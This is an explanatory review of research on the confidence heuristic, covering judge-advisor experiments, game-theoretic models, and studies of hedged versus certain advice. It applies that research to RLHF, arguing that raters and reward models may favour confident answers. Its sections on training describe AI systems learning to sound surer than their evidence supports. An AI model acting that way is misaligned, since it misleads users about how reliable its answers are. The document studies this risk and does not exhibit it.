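# The confidence heuristic in advice-taking and its implications for hedged AI answers

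## What the confidence heuristic is and how AI answers are rated

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. The term dates from the 1990s, and most of the research on it concerns human advisors, such as financial consultants, eyewitnesses, and strangers estimating numbers in a laboratory. People who ask for advice often know less than the person they ask, so they judge the advice partly by how sure that person sounds. Companies train AI systems partly on human ratings of their answers, so if raters reward a confident tone, training could make those systems sound surer than they should.

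Suppose someone asks what year the Suez Canal opened and gets two answers, "The answer is 1869" and "I'm not sure, but I think the answer is 1869." Both give the correct year. The second begins with a hedge, which is wording that marks a statement as uncertain. It is a first-person hedge because it concerns the speaker's own knowledge. Which answer would a person follow, and which would a rater, someone who scores or compares AI answers, score higher?

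How much people follow an answer (reliance) can differ from how well they think of it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) measured both in the same experiments in *Cheap talk and credibility*. They asked participants to rate an advisor's competence, reliability and other qualities, and separately recorded how far each participant moved toward the advice. The two measures correlated at 0.44 in one experiment and at only 0.20 in another.

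If both answers had said 1896, the hedge would have been the most useful part of either, because it gives the reader a reason to check. A rater who does not know the date cannot tell whether an answer is right and has little except the wording to judge by. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models, which are trained to predict the answers raters would prefer, on pairs much like this one. They found that the models tend to score the hedged version lower.

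### The judge–advisor system

Much of the evidence on advice comes from one experimental design, the judge–advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, call it the predominant design in the field. It runs in three stages:

1. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate alone.
2. The judge receives advice, usually another person's estimate of the same thing.
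3. The judge gives a final estimate, and is free to revise the first one or to leave it as it was.

Typical tasks are estimating the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities. Sah and colleagues had participants guess people's weights from photographs of only the head and shoulders. They told participants that the advisors had seen full-body pictures, which gave participants good reason to consider the advice.

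Numerical tasks are popular because they let researchers measure advice-taking on a continuous scale. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance between first estimate and advice that the judge covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses a weight of 150 pounds from a photograph. The advisor says 180, and the judge settles on 165. The judge moved 15 of a possible 30 pounds, so the weight of advice is 15/30 = 0.5. A judge who stayed at 150 would score 0, and one who switched to 180 would score 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, point out that the formula makes the final estimate a weighted average of the advice and the first guess, which here is 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 150 = 165.

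When judge and advisor have equally good information, the best weight on the advice is one half, because averaging two independent guesses cancels some of the error in each. People usually give advice less weight. Himmelstein and Budescu put the common average at 0.2 to 0.3, though it varies considerably with the task and the advisor. Researchers have also applied the measure to AI advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI system and 0.44 for advice from a human expert.

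To test for the confidence heuristic, an experimenter keeps the advice the same and varies only how sure the advisor sounds. If judges shift their estimates further toward 180 after hearing "180, and I'm 95% sure" than after "180, and I'm 30% sure", the advisor's expressed confidence caused the difference.

The measure is undefined when the advice matches the judge's first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. It can also be zero when advice has had a real effect. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found in six experiments that judges often kept their own number when the advice was close to it, but became more confident in that number. The measure also doesn't suit the many questions people ask AI systems that have no numerical answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) keeps the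 three stages but asks participants to choose between two predictions and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale, both before and after they see the AI's prediction and explanation. Reliance is then measured as a switched choice or a change in confidence.

### Expressed confidence, accuracy and calibration

Expressed confidence is how sure a speaker says they are or appears to be, whatever they privately believe. Accuracy is whether the speaker is right. Calibration is how well expressed confidence matches accuracy, though researchers who study human advisors and those who study machine learning use the term differently.

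In the advice studies, a calibrated advisor is sure when right and unsure when wrong. This sense of the word goes back to *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), a paper on courtroom testimony by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues. Machine-learning researchers more often call a system calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct.

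The four fictional advisors in Sah and colleagues' first experiment show how much the definitions can differ. Each advisor was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them.

| Advisor | Average stated confidence | Right answers in first five | Calibrated in the advice-study sense? | Gap between confidence and share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 95% | 5 | Yes | 5 points |
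| Unsure and wrong | 30% | 0 | Yes | 30 points |
| Sure and wrong | 95% | 0 | No | 95 points |
| Unsure and right | 30% | 5 | No | 70 points |

The study counts the unsure, wrong advisor as well calibrated. By the frequency test, however, that advisor was overconfident, because they stated 30% confidence and were never right. Five answers are too few to settle the matter, and a frequency test needs a much longer record, since an advisor who really was right 30% of the time would get all five wrong about once in six tries.

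A speaker can also meet one definition and fail the other. Someone who claims 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time passes the frequency test, but listeners can't use that confidence to tell which answers are right. Someone who claims 99% confidence in every correct answer and 98% in every wrong one separates them perfectly but can still be far too confident.

The two senses of "calibration" don't divide neatly between the two fields either. Fein and colleagues test the "calibration" of reward models by labelling answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and computing a rank correlation between the labels and correctness, which is closer to the advice-study sense. That sense is also easier to apply to verbal hedges. Anyone can check whether "I'm not sure" appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, but a frequency test requires first deciding what probability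 the phrase stands for.

### From ratings to a trained model

Raters' opinions reach an AI system mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) breaks the method into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The developer starts with a language model that can already follow a user's question, typically after further training on example answers. The model produces two or more answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Many such choices make up the preference data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real pair of answers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred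 the answer with the caveat, but that answer also had the right name and came in full sentences, and the preference label alone does not show which of these the rater was rewarding.

The developer next trains a reward model on the preference data. The reward model gives every answer a numerical score, r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices. The standard assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

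P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Suppose raters see many pairs that differ only in a first-person hedge, and pick the unhedged answer 60 times in 100. The best fit to these choices scores the unhedged answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, which amounts to a small penalty on hedging.

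In the last step, the developer uses reinforcement learning to change the language model so that its answers score higher. The training objective also penalizes drift from the starting model, with a strength, usually written τ, that the developer sets. At the exact optimum of this objective, the odds of the model giving A instead of B are the starting odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ). If the model began by hedging half the time, a lead of 0.41 for the flat answer and a τ of 1 would leave it giving the flat answer 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. With a τ of 0.1, the same lead would raise that to about 98%. Real training runs do not land exactly on this optimum, and the 60–40 split is an assumption, but the arithmetic shows how training can turn a weak habit among raters into a much stronger one in the model.

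RLHF is only one part of how developers now train models. Some train directly on preference pairs without a reward model, and for mathematics and code, developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic correctness check. AI systems also supply some of the preference data. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, but that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Raters' habits are therefore one of several influences on how confident a current model sounds, and outsiders cannot tell how large that influence is.

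### How a rater differs from a judge

Findings from advice studies may not apply directly to ratings of AI answers. Like the judge in those studies, a rater has to evaluate someone else's answer. But the rater often never learns the right answer, usually compares answers side by side, and loses nothing by choosing wrongly.

Some judges receive accuracy feedback, which shows them whether the advice was right. In the first experiment by Sah and colleagues, participants learned the person's actual weight after each of the first five photographs, so they could soon tell a good advisor from a bad one. Other advice experiments deliberately withhold this feedback, which brings them closer to the rater's situation. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that there is typically no "true label" to check a rater's preference against, so quality control tends to test agreement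 instead. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers hired raters for their InstructGPT model, they screened them for agreement with the researchers' own judgments, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Such a screen catches a rater who falls for a confident error only if the researchers did not fall for it too.

Some evaluations leave little room for a confident tone to mislead raters. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters saw the reference answer beside the two responses and had instructions to put correctness first, considering length, fluency and politeness only when the responses were otherwise tied.

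The side-by-side format also changes the task. A judge commits to an estimate and then weighs one piece of advice against it, whereas a rater usually sees two finished answers at once without having recorded one of their own. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which raters see one question with two answers in random order and say which they would prefer to like or endorse. If the answers agree in substance, raters can choose only by the wording. Some interfaces also rule out a tie. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that had no midpoint, and the developers then reduced the graded responses to a win or loss for training.

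Such choices may not express settled preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often construct a preference on the spot when they must answer a question under time pressure. Their data concern harm and other matters of value, and they accept that raters probably hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Neither answer seems clearly better when the two differ only by "I'm not sure, but".

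Sah and colleagues gave their judges lottery tickets for accuracy, with prizes of $100, so trusting the wrong advisor could reduce a judge's chance of winning. The raters in *Too Good to Be Real?* were paid by the hour whichever answer they chose. Careful rating takes effort, and the company buying the ratings cannot observe that effort directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a careless rater as someone tossing a coin, which would add noise to the preference data without favoring hedged or unhedged answers. A careless rater who goes by tone would be worse for training, because all of that rater's errors would favor the same kind of answer.

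Companies can discourage careless rating by mixing in check questions and paying bonuses. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested a version in which each rater made nine comparisons, two of them checks. The researchers chose the checks from pairs in which an existing reward model gave one answer a more than 99.99% probability of being preferred. A bonus tied to these checks rewards raters for choosing the answer people are expected to prefer, which may not be the correct one.

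## The theory of why confidence persuades, and its direct tests

Someone who knows little about a question, and is talking to someone who knows more, can sometimes do no better than follow whoever sounds surer. J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen worked out when this is so in the 1995 paper that named the confidence heuristic. Their work was purely theoretical and used a model from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the model and reports the first experiments to test all of it.

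### Two friends and two restaurants

The model concerns two people who want the same thing but know different amounts about how to get it. In an example from Pulford and colleagues, Ava and Ben are choosing between two restaurants, Thai Break and Pasta Milestone. Ava's sister has eaten at both and found Thai Break much better. Ben has no information about either. Both would most like to eat together at the better restaurant. Their second choice is to eat together at the worse one, and the worst outcome is failing to agree and missing the meal.

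Suppose Ava is 90% sure that Thai Break is the better restaurant, and Ben is 60% sure that Pasta Milestone is. Eating together at the better restaurant is worth 2 points to each of them, eating together at the worse one is worth 1, and missing the meal is worth 0.

If Ava and Ben could pool what they know, they could combine their evidence by multiplying the odds. Ava's information makes the odds 9 to 1 for Thai Break, and Ben's hunch makes them 3 to 2 for Pasta Milestone. If the two pieces of information are independent and neither restaurant was the favorite beforehand, the combined odds are 9 × 2/3, or 6 to 1 for Thai Break, a probability of about 86%.

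| What they do | Expected points for each |
|---|---|
| Both go to Thai Break | 0.86 × 2 + 0.14 × 1 = 1.86 |
| Both go to Pasta Milestone | 0.14 × 2 + 0.86 × 1 = 1.14 |
| Each follows their own information | 0 |

Ben cannot do this calculation because he doesn't know how good Ava's information is. He knows only that she sounds surer than he feels, but if he defers to her for that reason, he makes the choice that their combined evidence favors. This holds whatever the numbers are, because with two options and two independent pieces of evidence, the combined odds favor the option that the stronger piece supports. Thomas and McFadyen proved a more general result of this kind for pairs with shared interests and unequal information.

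Their result needs two assumptions:

1. People express confidence in proportion to how sure they are, and how sure they are depends on the strength of what they know.
2. People find a claim more persuasive the more confidently the speaker expresses it.

Thomas and McFadyen treated proportionate confidence as a social norm, whereas Pulford and colleagues think it may be automatic or even instinctive. In either case, the heuristic works only if most people express confidence proportionately.

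The influence of confidence also depends on the question. If Ava tells Ben what her sister said, he can judge the evidence and doesn't need to rely on her tone. Thomas and McFadyen suggested that the heuristic applies especially when people can't share their evidence directly, as when two people compare how big something looks. On questions with a demonstrable answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others by argument without sounding sure.

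### Where the rule fails

Thomas and McFadyen restricted their model to people with common interests because a speaker with different interests may have a reason to sound sure whatever the truth is. For example, a used-car dealer who tells a customer that a car is good for at least five more years knows far more about the car than the customer does, but has a reason to sound sure about any car on the lot. If the dealer would say the same of a good car and a bad one, the statement gives the customer no information about which kind this car is.

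The rule can also fail between friends who are honest and want only a good dinner. Suppose Ben, who always sounds certain, says Pasta Milestone is definitely better, while Ava, who chooses her words carefully, says she is fairly sure Thai Break is better. If they follow whoever sounds surer, they go to Pasta Milestone and expect 1.14 points each instead of 1.86.

Ben and Ava need to express confidence on a shared scale. If both exaggerated by the same amount, Ava would still sound surer than Ben and they would still end up at Thai Break. If one exaggerated more than the other, the surer speaker might not have the better evidence. Pulford and colleagues cite work by Bang and others (2017) in which group members tended to match their statements of confidence to a common scale, which would give some protection in conversation. An AI system could break this assumption without intending to mislead.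 If training rewards a sure tone for its own sake, readers can no longer judge the strength of the evidence from the tone.

A listener who knew that a speaker tended to be over- or underconfident could correct for it. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, give the example of two classmates who both scored 70% on the last test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Now Anna says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma says 70%. Judging by that test, Anna's real chance is nearer 60% and Emma's nearer 80%, so Emma is the better person to ask.

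To test whether people correct for exaggerated confidence, Stanciu and Fiser had 60 people watch pairs of fictional players for 120 rounds of a guessing game, with the right answer shown each time. The participants then placed 60 bets, knowing only the two players' conflicting answers and how sure each player was. Someone who corrected for exaggeration would sometimes have backed the less confident player, but the participants' bets did not fit that prediction. They do seem to have taken some account of the players' records, since confident players had more influence only when they were also well calibrated. In other experiments, listeners penalized confident speakers more clearly after seeing their errors.

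### Three experiments with unequal evidence

Pulford and colleagues tested the model by giving two people evidence of unequal quality, letting them talk, and recording whose answer prevailed. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students played witnesses to a crime. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the culprit, like those British police use, and both saw the same nine photographs of suspects. One student's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs, the target, while the other's did not strongly resemble any of them. The students could describe their likenesses but not show them, and they had two minutes to talk before each wrote down an answer. The student with the better likeness changed from round to round, and neither was told who had it.

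The payments gave the pair a common interest. Each got 40 pence if both chose the culprit, 20 pence if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

The second experiment replaced the faces with geometric shapes. Both members of a pair saw the same two test shapes and had to decide which was closer in size to a target shape. One member's target was clearly closer in size to one of the test shapes, while the other member's target was midway between them. The third experiment used the shapes again, but some pairs talked face to face and others typed messages on Slack from separate rooms.

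| | Experiment 1: faces | Experiment 2: shapes | Experiment 3: shapes, by talk or messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 | 82 | 78 |
| Average payment | £7.44 | £5.64 | £3.54, plus course credit |
| Average confidence with strong evidence (0–100) | 70 | 84 | 82 |
| Average confidence with weak evidence (0–100) | 57 | 68 | 71 |
| Pair agreed on the answer the strong evidence pointed to | 61% | 86% | 85% |
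| Pair agreed on another answer | 32% | 8% | 10% |

In each experiment, the better-informed partner was more confident and usually prevailed. Pulford and colleagues describe the effect as much larger with shapes than with faces, but that comparison depends on how the pairs would have chosen without talking. In pilot tests, people working alone picked the target face 7% of the time with weak evidence and 73% with strong evidence. If a person with weak evidence and a person with strong evidence chose separately, both would pick the target in only about 5% of rounds. The same calculation gives about 48% for the shapes, where there were just two options. Talking therefore raised agreement on the target by roughly 56 percentage points for faces and 38 for shapes.

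The researchers also counted every agreement on another face as a win for the less-informed partner. But in the pilot test, people with strong evidence chose a wrong face about a quarter of the time, so some of that 32% came from better-informed partners misreading their own pictures.

Recordings of the first experiment show tone influencing decisions. One pair compared numbers, and when one partner said 75 to 80, the other replied that this was a lot higher and gave way. But the students also spent much of their two minutes discussing details, such as an earring or the length of the ears. The shapes gave them less to discuss, and Pulford and colleagues think people rely more on confidence when their reasons are hard to put into words.

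These results fit the model, but they don't isolate the effect of sounding sure. The researchers varied the quality of the evidence and let partners express their confidence as they liked. Participants rated their confidence only after the discussion, when the less-informed partner had usually been persuaded. That partner often had no real view of their own and would lose money by disagreeing. Better information clearly tended to prevail when partners shared interests, but the experiments don't show how much of this was due to confidence rather than quicker answers or better descriptions.

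#### Face-to-face talk and messaging

The messaging condition is the closest of these tests to a conversation with a chatbot, because it removed faces, gestures and tone of voice. Pulford and colleagues expected this to weaken the heuristic, but they found no significant difference between the two channels in how confident the partners were or how often the better-informed one prevailed. The experiment had only 39 pairs divided between the channels, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. It does show, however, that the pattern doesn't depend on seeing or hearing the other person.

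The partners who typed to each other rarely discussed how sure they were, although some gave numbers. Mostly the better-informed partner just proposed an answer. Across both channels, people proposed an answer first in 73% of rounds when they had strong evidence and in 27% when they had weak evidence. People who proposed first more often also persuaded their partners more often, with correlations of about 0.4 whether their evidence was strong or weak. Speaking first without proposing an answer, for example by asking what the other person thought, made no significant difference.

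A chatbot user gets no such cue. The chatbot always proposes the answer, however weak its grounds, so the user can learn how sure to be only from the wording. If people treat a quick answer as a sign of knowledge, as these students seem to have done, even an answer that makes no claim of certainty may sound confident.

In the third experiment, people with weak evidence persuaded their partners more often if they scored high on dominance and low on openness to experience, which may be one way the heuristic fails. The first two experiments found no link between personality and persuasiveness, so this result needs to be replicated.

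### When one partner gains by misleading the other

Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) tested the car dealer's situation in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*. They gave 55 pairs of students the shape task with different payoffs. If both students chose the right shape, each earned 30 points, and if both chose the wrong one, each earned 20. A student who alone chose the right shape earned 60, while the partner got 10 or nothing. The better-informed student could therefore earn twice as much by steering the partner to the wrong shape as by honestly sharing the right one. At the end, two students picked by lottery received their points from one round in pounds.

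The better-informed student proposed the right answer first in 63% of rounds, proposed the wrong answer first in 6%, and let the partner propose first in the other 31%. The researchers interpret most of this holding back as a deliberate way of seeming unsure. But in their earlier 2018 experiment with messaging, where nobody had anything to gain by hiding an answer, the better-informed partner also let the other go first in 27% of rounds, so much of the 31% may have been ordinary hesitation.

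The outright lies are easier to interpret. When a better-informed student proposed the wrong answer and stuck to it, the partner accepted it about 81% of the time. When the student proposed the right answer first, the partner chose it about 80% of the time. The less-informed students trusted true and false first answers about equally, even though they knew the payoffs and knew that their information and their partner's might differ in quality. They were more trusting than the car dealer example suggests, but they also rejected about one honest suggestion in five, which lowered their own payoffs.

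People do become warier in some competitive settings. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) cites an experiment by Watson and Morgan in which people took less advice from a competitor than from a partner. This was sensible because the competitors were more likely to mislead them.

### Why following confident advice need not be a bias

The judge–advisor studies of the 1990s and early 2000s had already found that confident advisors had more influence. Sah and colleagues list several, including Sniezek and Buckley (1995) and Sniezek and Van Swol (2001). The advisors in these studies were real participants who expressed however much confidence they had, and, as in the model, their confidence often correlated with accuracy.

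It is hard to say whether judges who favor confident advisors are making a mistake, because those advisors may be right more often. Suppose advisors are right 80% of the time when they sound sure and 55% when they don't. Judges who follow sure advice more often will be more accurate, so a researcher who sees only that they favor confident advisors cannot tell whether they are biased or sensible. In Sniezek and Van Swol's experiments, the judges were more likely being sensible. Advisors earned a reward when the judge was right, so they had a reason to match their confidence to their accuracy, and the judges knew it. Many professional advisors earn their money when people buy or follow their advice, which doesn't give them that reason.

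The link between confidence and accuracy also varies across settings. Sah and colleagues cite some studies that found a weak link and others that found none, so a habit of trusting confidence that serves people well in one setting could mislead them in another.

To show a bias, then, a researcher has to show that people respond to confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) describes the rational standard. If an advisor and a decision-maker are about equally accurate, a difference in their average confidence should not change how much influence the advisor has. The decision-maker should rescale the advisor's confidence before weighing the advice, as a student who knew Anna's record would discount her 90%.

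### The overconfident stock advisor

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, varied confidence separately from accuracy. They used the term "confidence heuristic" independently of Thomas and McFadyen. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisors who estimated the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments.

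Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release issued three years before the paper, reports some numbers from the two psychologists' experiments. The advisors judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

A preference like this can be expensive. Suppose both advisors make the same predictions about whether stocks will rise or fall and are right 75% of the time, but one claims to be 75% confident and the other 95%. A client who took the 95% literally would think it fair to stake £19 to win £1, and would lose an average of £4 on each such bet.

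In the second and third experiments, an advisor's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought that advisor was. In the third, it also affected how many of the advisor's forecasts they believed had been on the right side, meaning above 50% for a stock that rose or below 50% for one that fell. Both beliefs were related to which advisor they preferred. These effects are stronger evidence of bias than the preference alone, because confidence distorted the students' impression of the advisors' records.

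Pulford and colleagues point out that research of this kind has typically used imaginary scenarios with no money at stake. Another limitation is that when a stock can only go up or down, an extreme forecast is also a more decisive one. Sah and colleagues cite an argument by Keren and Teigen that people may like such forecasts because they separate the options more sharply. A forecast of 52% gives little help to a client deciding whether to buy. Decisiveness could explain why the students wanted to hire the extreme advisor, but it explains less well why they thought that advisor had been right more often.

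### People who distrust a sure tone

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who scored low saw high confidence as a sign of expertise. People who scored high tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless certainty made sense in the situation.

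This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident advisor. But enjoying thinking is a different trait from resisting a tempting wrong answer, and the two studies used different measures. If Palmeira and Heath are right, a company's choice of raters could affect how its reward model scores hedged answers.

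Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next. An advisor could gain by lowering their average confidence, as long as it varied more. This fits Thomas and McFadyen's model, in which a speaker's confidence should rise and fall with what they know.

Listeners also use an advisor's confidence to judge their own answers. In Woo's experiments, people often became less confident in their answer when an advisor agreed with it but sounded unsure, even though the information they had was clear. The effect was most consistent when they had been much more confident than an expert advisor, so some of them may have been right to lower their confidence. Still, it suggests that hedging a correct answer may lead people to doubt what they already had right.

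### How large the effect is

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from judge–advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants. On average, judges moved 39% of the way toward the advice, somewhat more than the 20% to 30% that Himmelstein and Budescu give as typical. Bailey and colleagues could not rule out that the published studies overstate the figure.

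They did not estimate the effect of the advisor's confidence, because only a few of the studies had recorded it. The closest evidence they had was a comparison of how the experimenters had described the advisor. Judges moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was poor (for example, from a novice), 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice was good (for example, from an expert). If a confident tone persuades by making an advisor seem more knowledgeable, as Price and Stone's results suggest, it might work much like an expert's label. But the label comes from the experimenter, who presumably has no reason to exaggerate, while the tone comes from the advisor. The 16-point gap between the good and poor descriptions gives only a rough idea of how much a judge's view of an advisor can matter, and the effect of tone could be smaller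 or larger.

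## Experiments separating unsure advisors from uncertain advice

In Thomas and McFadyen's model, a speaker's confidence varies only in degree, but people can express uncertainty about their own knowledge or about the outcome itself. A weather forecaster who says "I'm not sure, but I think it will rain tomorrow" is describing her own knowledge. If she says "There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow", she is describing the weather, and she may be entirely sure that 70% is right. The first statement contains a first-person hedge, while the second is uncertain advice, which gives a range of outcomes or the chance of one.

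Earlier research had found that people prefer confident advisors to uncertain ones, but it left open whether they dislike uncertain advice or only advisors who sound unsure.

### Crossing the advisor's confidence with the certainty of the advice

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested reactions to unsure advisors and to uncertain advice separately in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events, such as the results of that day's sports games. The sports advice came from betting-market data and was always good, and the researchers varied only its wording. Chicago Booth Review's summary, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), gives examples of the wording, adapted here to a single game.

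| | Certain advice | Uncertain advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident advisor | "The Cubs will win this game." | "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win this game." |
| Unsure advisor | "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win." | "I am not sure, but I think there is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win." |

Gaertig and Simmons also tried two more kinds of uncertain advice. One was a comparison without numbers, such as saying that the Cubs are "more likely" to win. The other was a range, such as a forecast that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points.

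In most of the studies, participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed. They gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were not sure, but not to advisors who gave ranges, probabilities or "more likely" statements. They sometimes rated this second group higher than advisors who gave certain advice.

An advisor who gives a 57% chance is admitting a great deal of uncertainty, since that is not much better than a coin toss. Participants accepted this, yet they penalized advisors who said "I am not sure" without saying how uncertain the outcome was. They seem to have reacted to what the wording implied about the advisor rather than to the amount of uncertainty in the forecast.

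In two further studies, participants chose between two advisors, and most chose the one who gave uncertain advice. Raters face a similar choice when they compare two AI answers, although the answers are usually not forecasts.

The one exception was that participants disliked it when an otherwise confident advisor added "probably". This is puzzling because they accepted "more likely", which is also vague and also means that one outcome has the better odds. Perhaps "more likely" sounds like a comparison of the two teams, while "probably" sounds like an advisor backing away from a claim. Whatever the reason, advisors can be penalized for a hedge even if it avoids the word "I".

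These results and Price and Stone's finding that students preferred a financial advisor who gave more extreme probabilities can both be true. Both of Price and Stone's advisors gave probabilities, so the students chose between moderate and extreme ones, whereas Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction. People could be happy to hear a probability and still prefer the advisor whose probabilities are closer to 0 or 100%.

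### Do people act on uncertain advice?

After studying ratings, Gaertig and Simmons measured reliance on advice in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023). In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made numerical predictions, saw an advisor's forecast, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. In most of the studies, they chose to submit either their own number or the advisor's. In two, they could revise their estimate, and the researchers calculated the weight of advice.

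Some participants saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others saw the same best guess with a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. The advisor was a statistical model in ten studies and a person in the other two.

| What participants predicted | Participants | Measure | Best guess only | With an interval |
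|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points scored by a basketball team | 377 | Chose the advisor's number | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Hits in a baseball game | 1,076 | Chose the advisor's number | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Points in a football game | 3,842 | Chose the advisor's number | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| US deaths from COVID-19 about three weeks ahead | 3,622 | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Answers given by 100 people in a survey | 1,959 | Chose the advisor's number | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) |

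People followed the advice more often when it came with an interval in 11 of the 12 studies, significantly so in seven. The gain was typically about three percentage points, which is small but the opposite of what a general dislike of uncertainty would produce. The only exception was the baseball study in the table, where people followed the advice less often with an interval, but not significantly so.

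The comparison was also milder than the one in the 2018 studies, because an advisor who offers a "best guess" has already admitted to guessing. The 2023 studies show that stating the size of the uncertainty then does no harm and usually helps a little. They don't show how an interval would compare with a flat claim that the teams will score 45 points.

Participants in the survey study rated the same predictions as more accurate when the advisor included an interval (5.7 or 5.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 without one). The width of the interval made no significant difference. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people care more about signs that an advisor has thought about uncertainty than about how much uncertainty there is.

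People may give that credit when the advisor hasn't earned it. In one baseball study, the advisor's forecasts were random numbers, and participants' own predictions were more accurate. Adding an interval to the forecasts still raised the share of choices that went to the advisor from 31.1% to 35.4%. An interval may persuade partly because it makes the advisor seem knowledgeable. If so, advisors could abuse it in the same way as a confident tone.

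Intervals also help people judge their own estimates. In the survey study, when a participant's first estimate fell outside the advisor's 95% interval, showing the interval raised the share who switched to the advisor's number from 36.3% to 46.3%. When the estimate fell inside, the share fell from 31.7% to 28.2%, which could have been chance. The COVID-19 study had a similar split, but the drop for estimates inside the interval was significant. This is a sensible way to use a range, since an estimate inside it is compatible with the advice and one outside it probably needs changing.

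### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

The 2018 results suggest that advisors should express uncertainty by talking about the world rather than themselves. Erik Løhre reported a similar result from experiments on decision-makers such as company leaders in *External and internal uncertainty and the confidence heuristic* (2020). People were more willing to accept uncertainty from someone who said "It is uncertain" than from someone who said "I am uncertain". He proposed that the confidence heuristic may apply mostly to statements like "I am uncertain".

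The first two studies in *When leaders disclose uncertainty* found a significant advantage for "it is uncertain", but the third found none when a chief executive went ahead and chose between two options. When asked what an uncertain chief executive should do, 67% of participants who read the "it" version and 58% of those who read the "I" version said the executive should be open about the uncertainty, a difference that was not significant.

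In both projects, people accepted "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information. An advisor who admits not knowing and then goes to find out may therefore avoid much of the penalty. An AI system can often do this if it can search the web, but not if it must answer from memory.

First-person wording can even help an advisor. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, review 1997 experiments by Fox and Malle in which participants chose between two houses in an earthquake zone. An expert described the risk to one house as "I am X% sure" and the risk to the other as "There is an X% chance", and between 60% and 70% of participants preferred the first. Most participants also preferred first-person advice from a professor but impersonal advice from an undergraduate. In their own experiments, Juanchich and colleagues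 likewise found that experts seemed more knowledgeable when they used "I", and laypeople when they used "it".

A plausible reason is that an expert's personal judgment is worth something in itself, while a layperson's is worth little without supporting outside facts. It is not obvious whether users see an AI system as more like an expert or a layperson.

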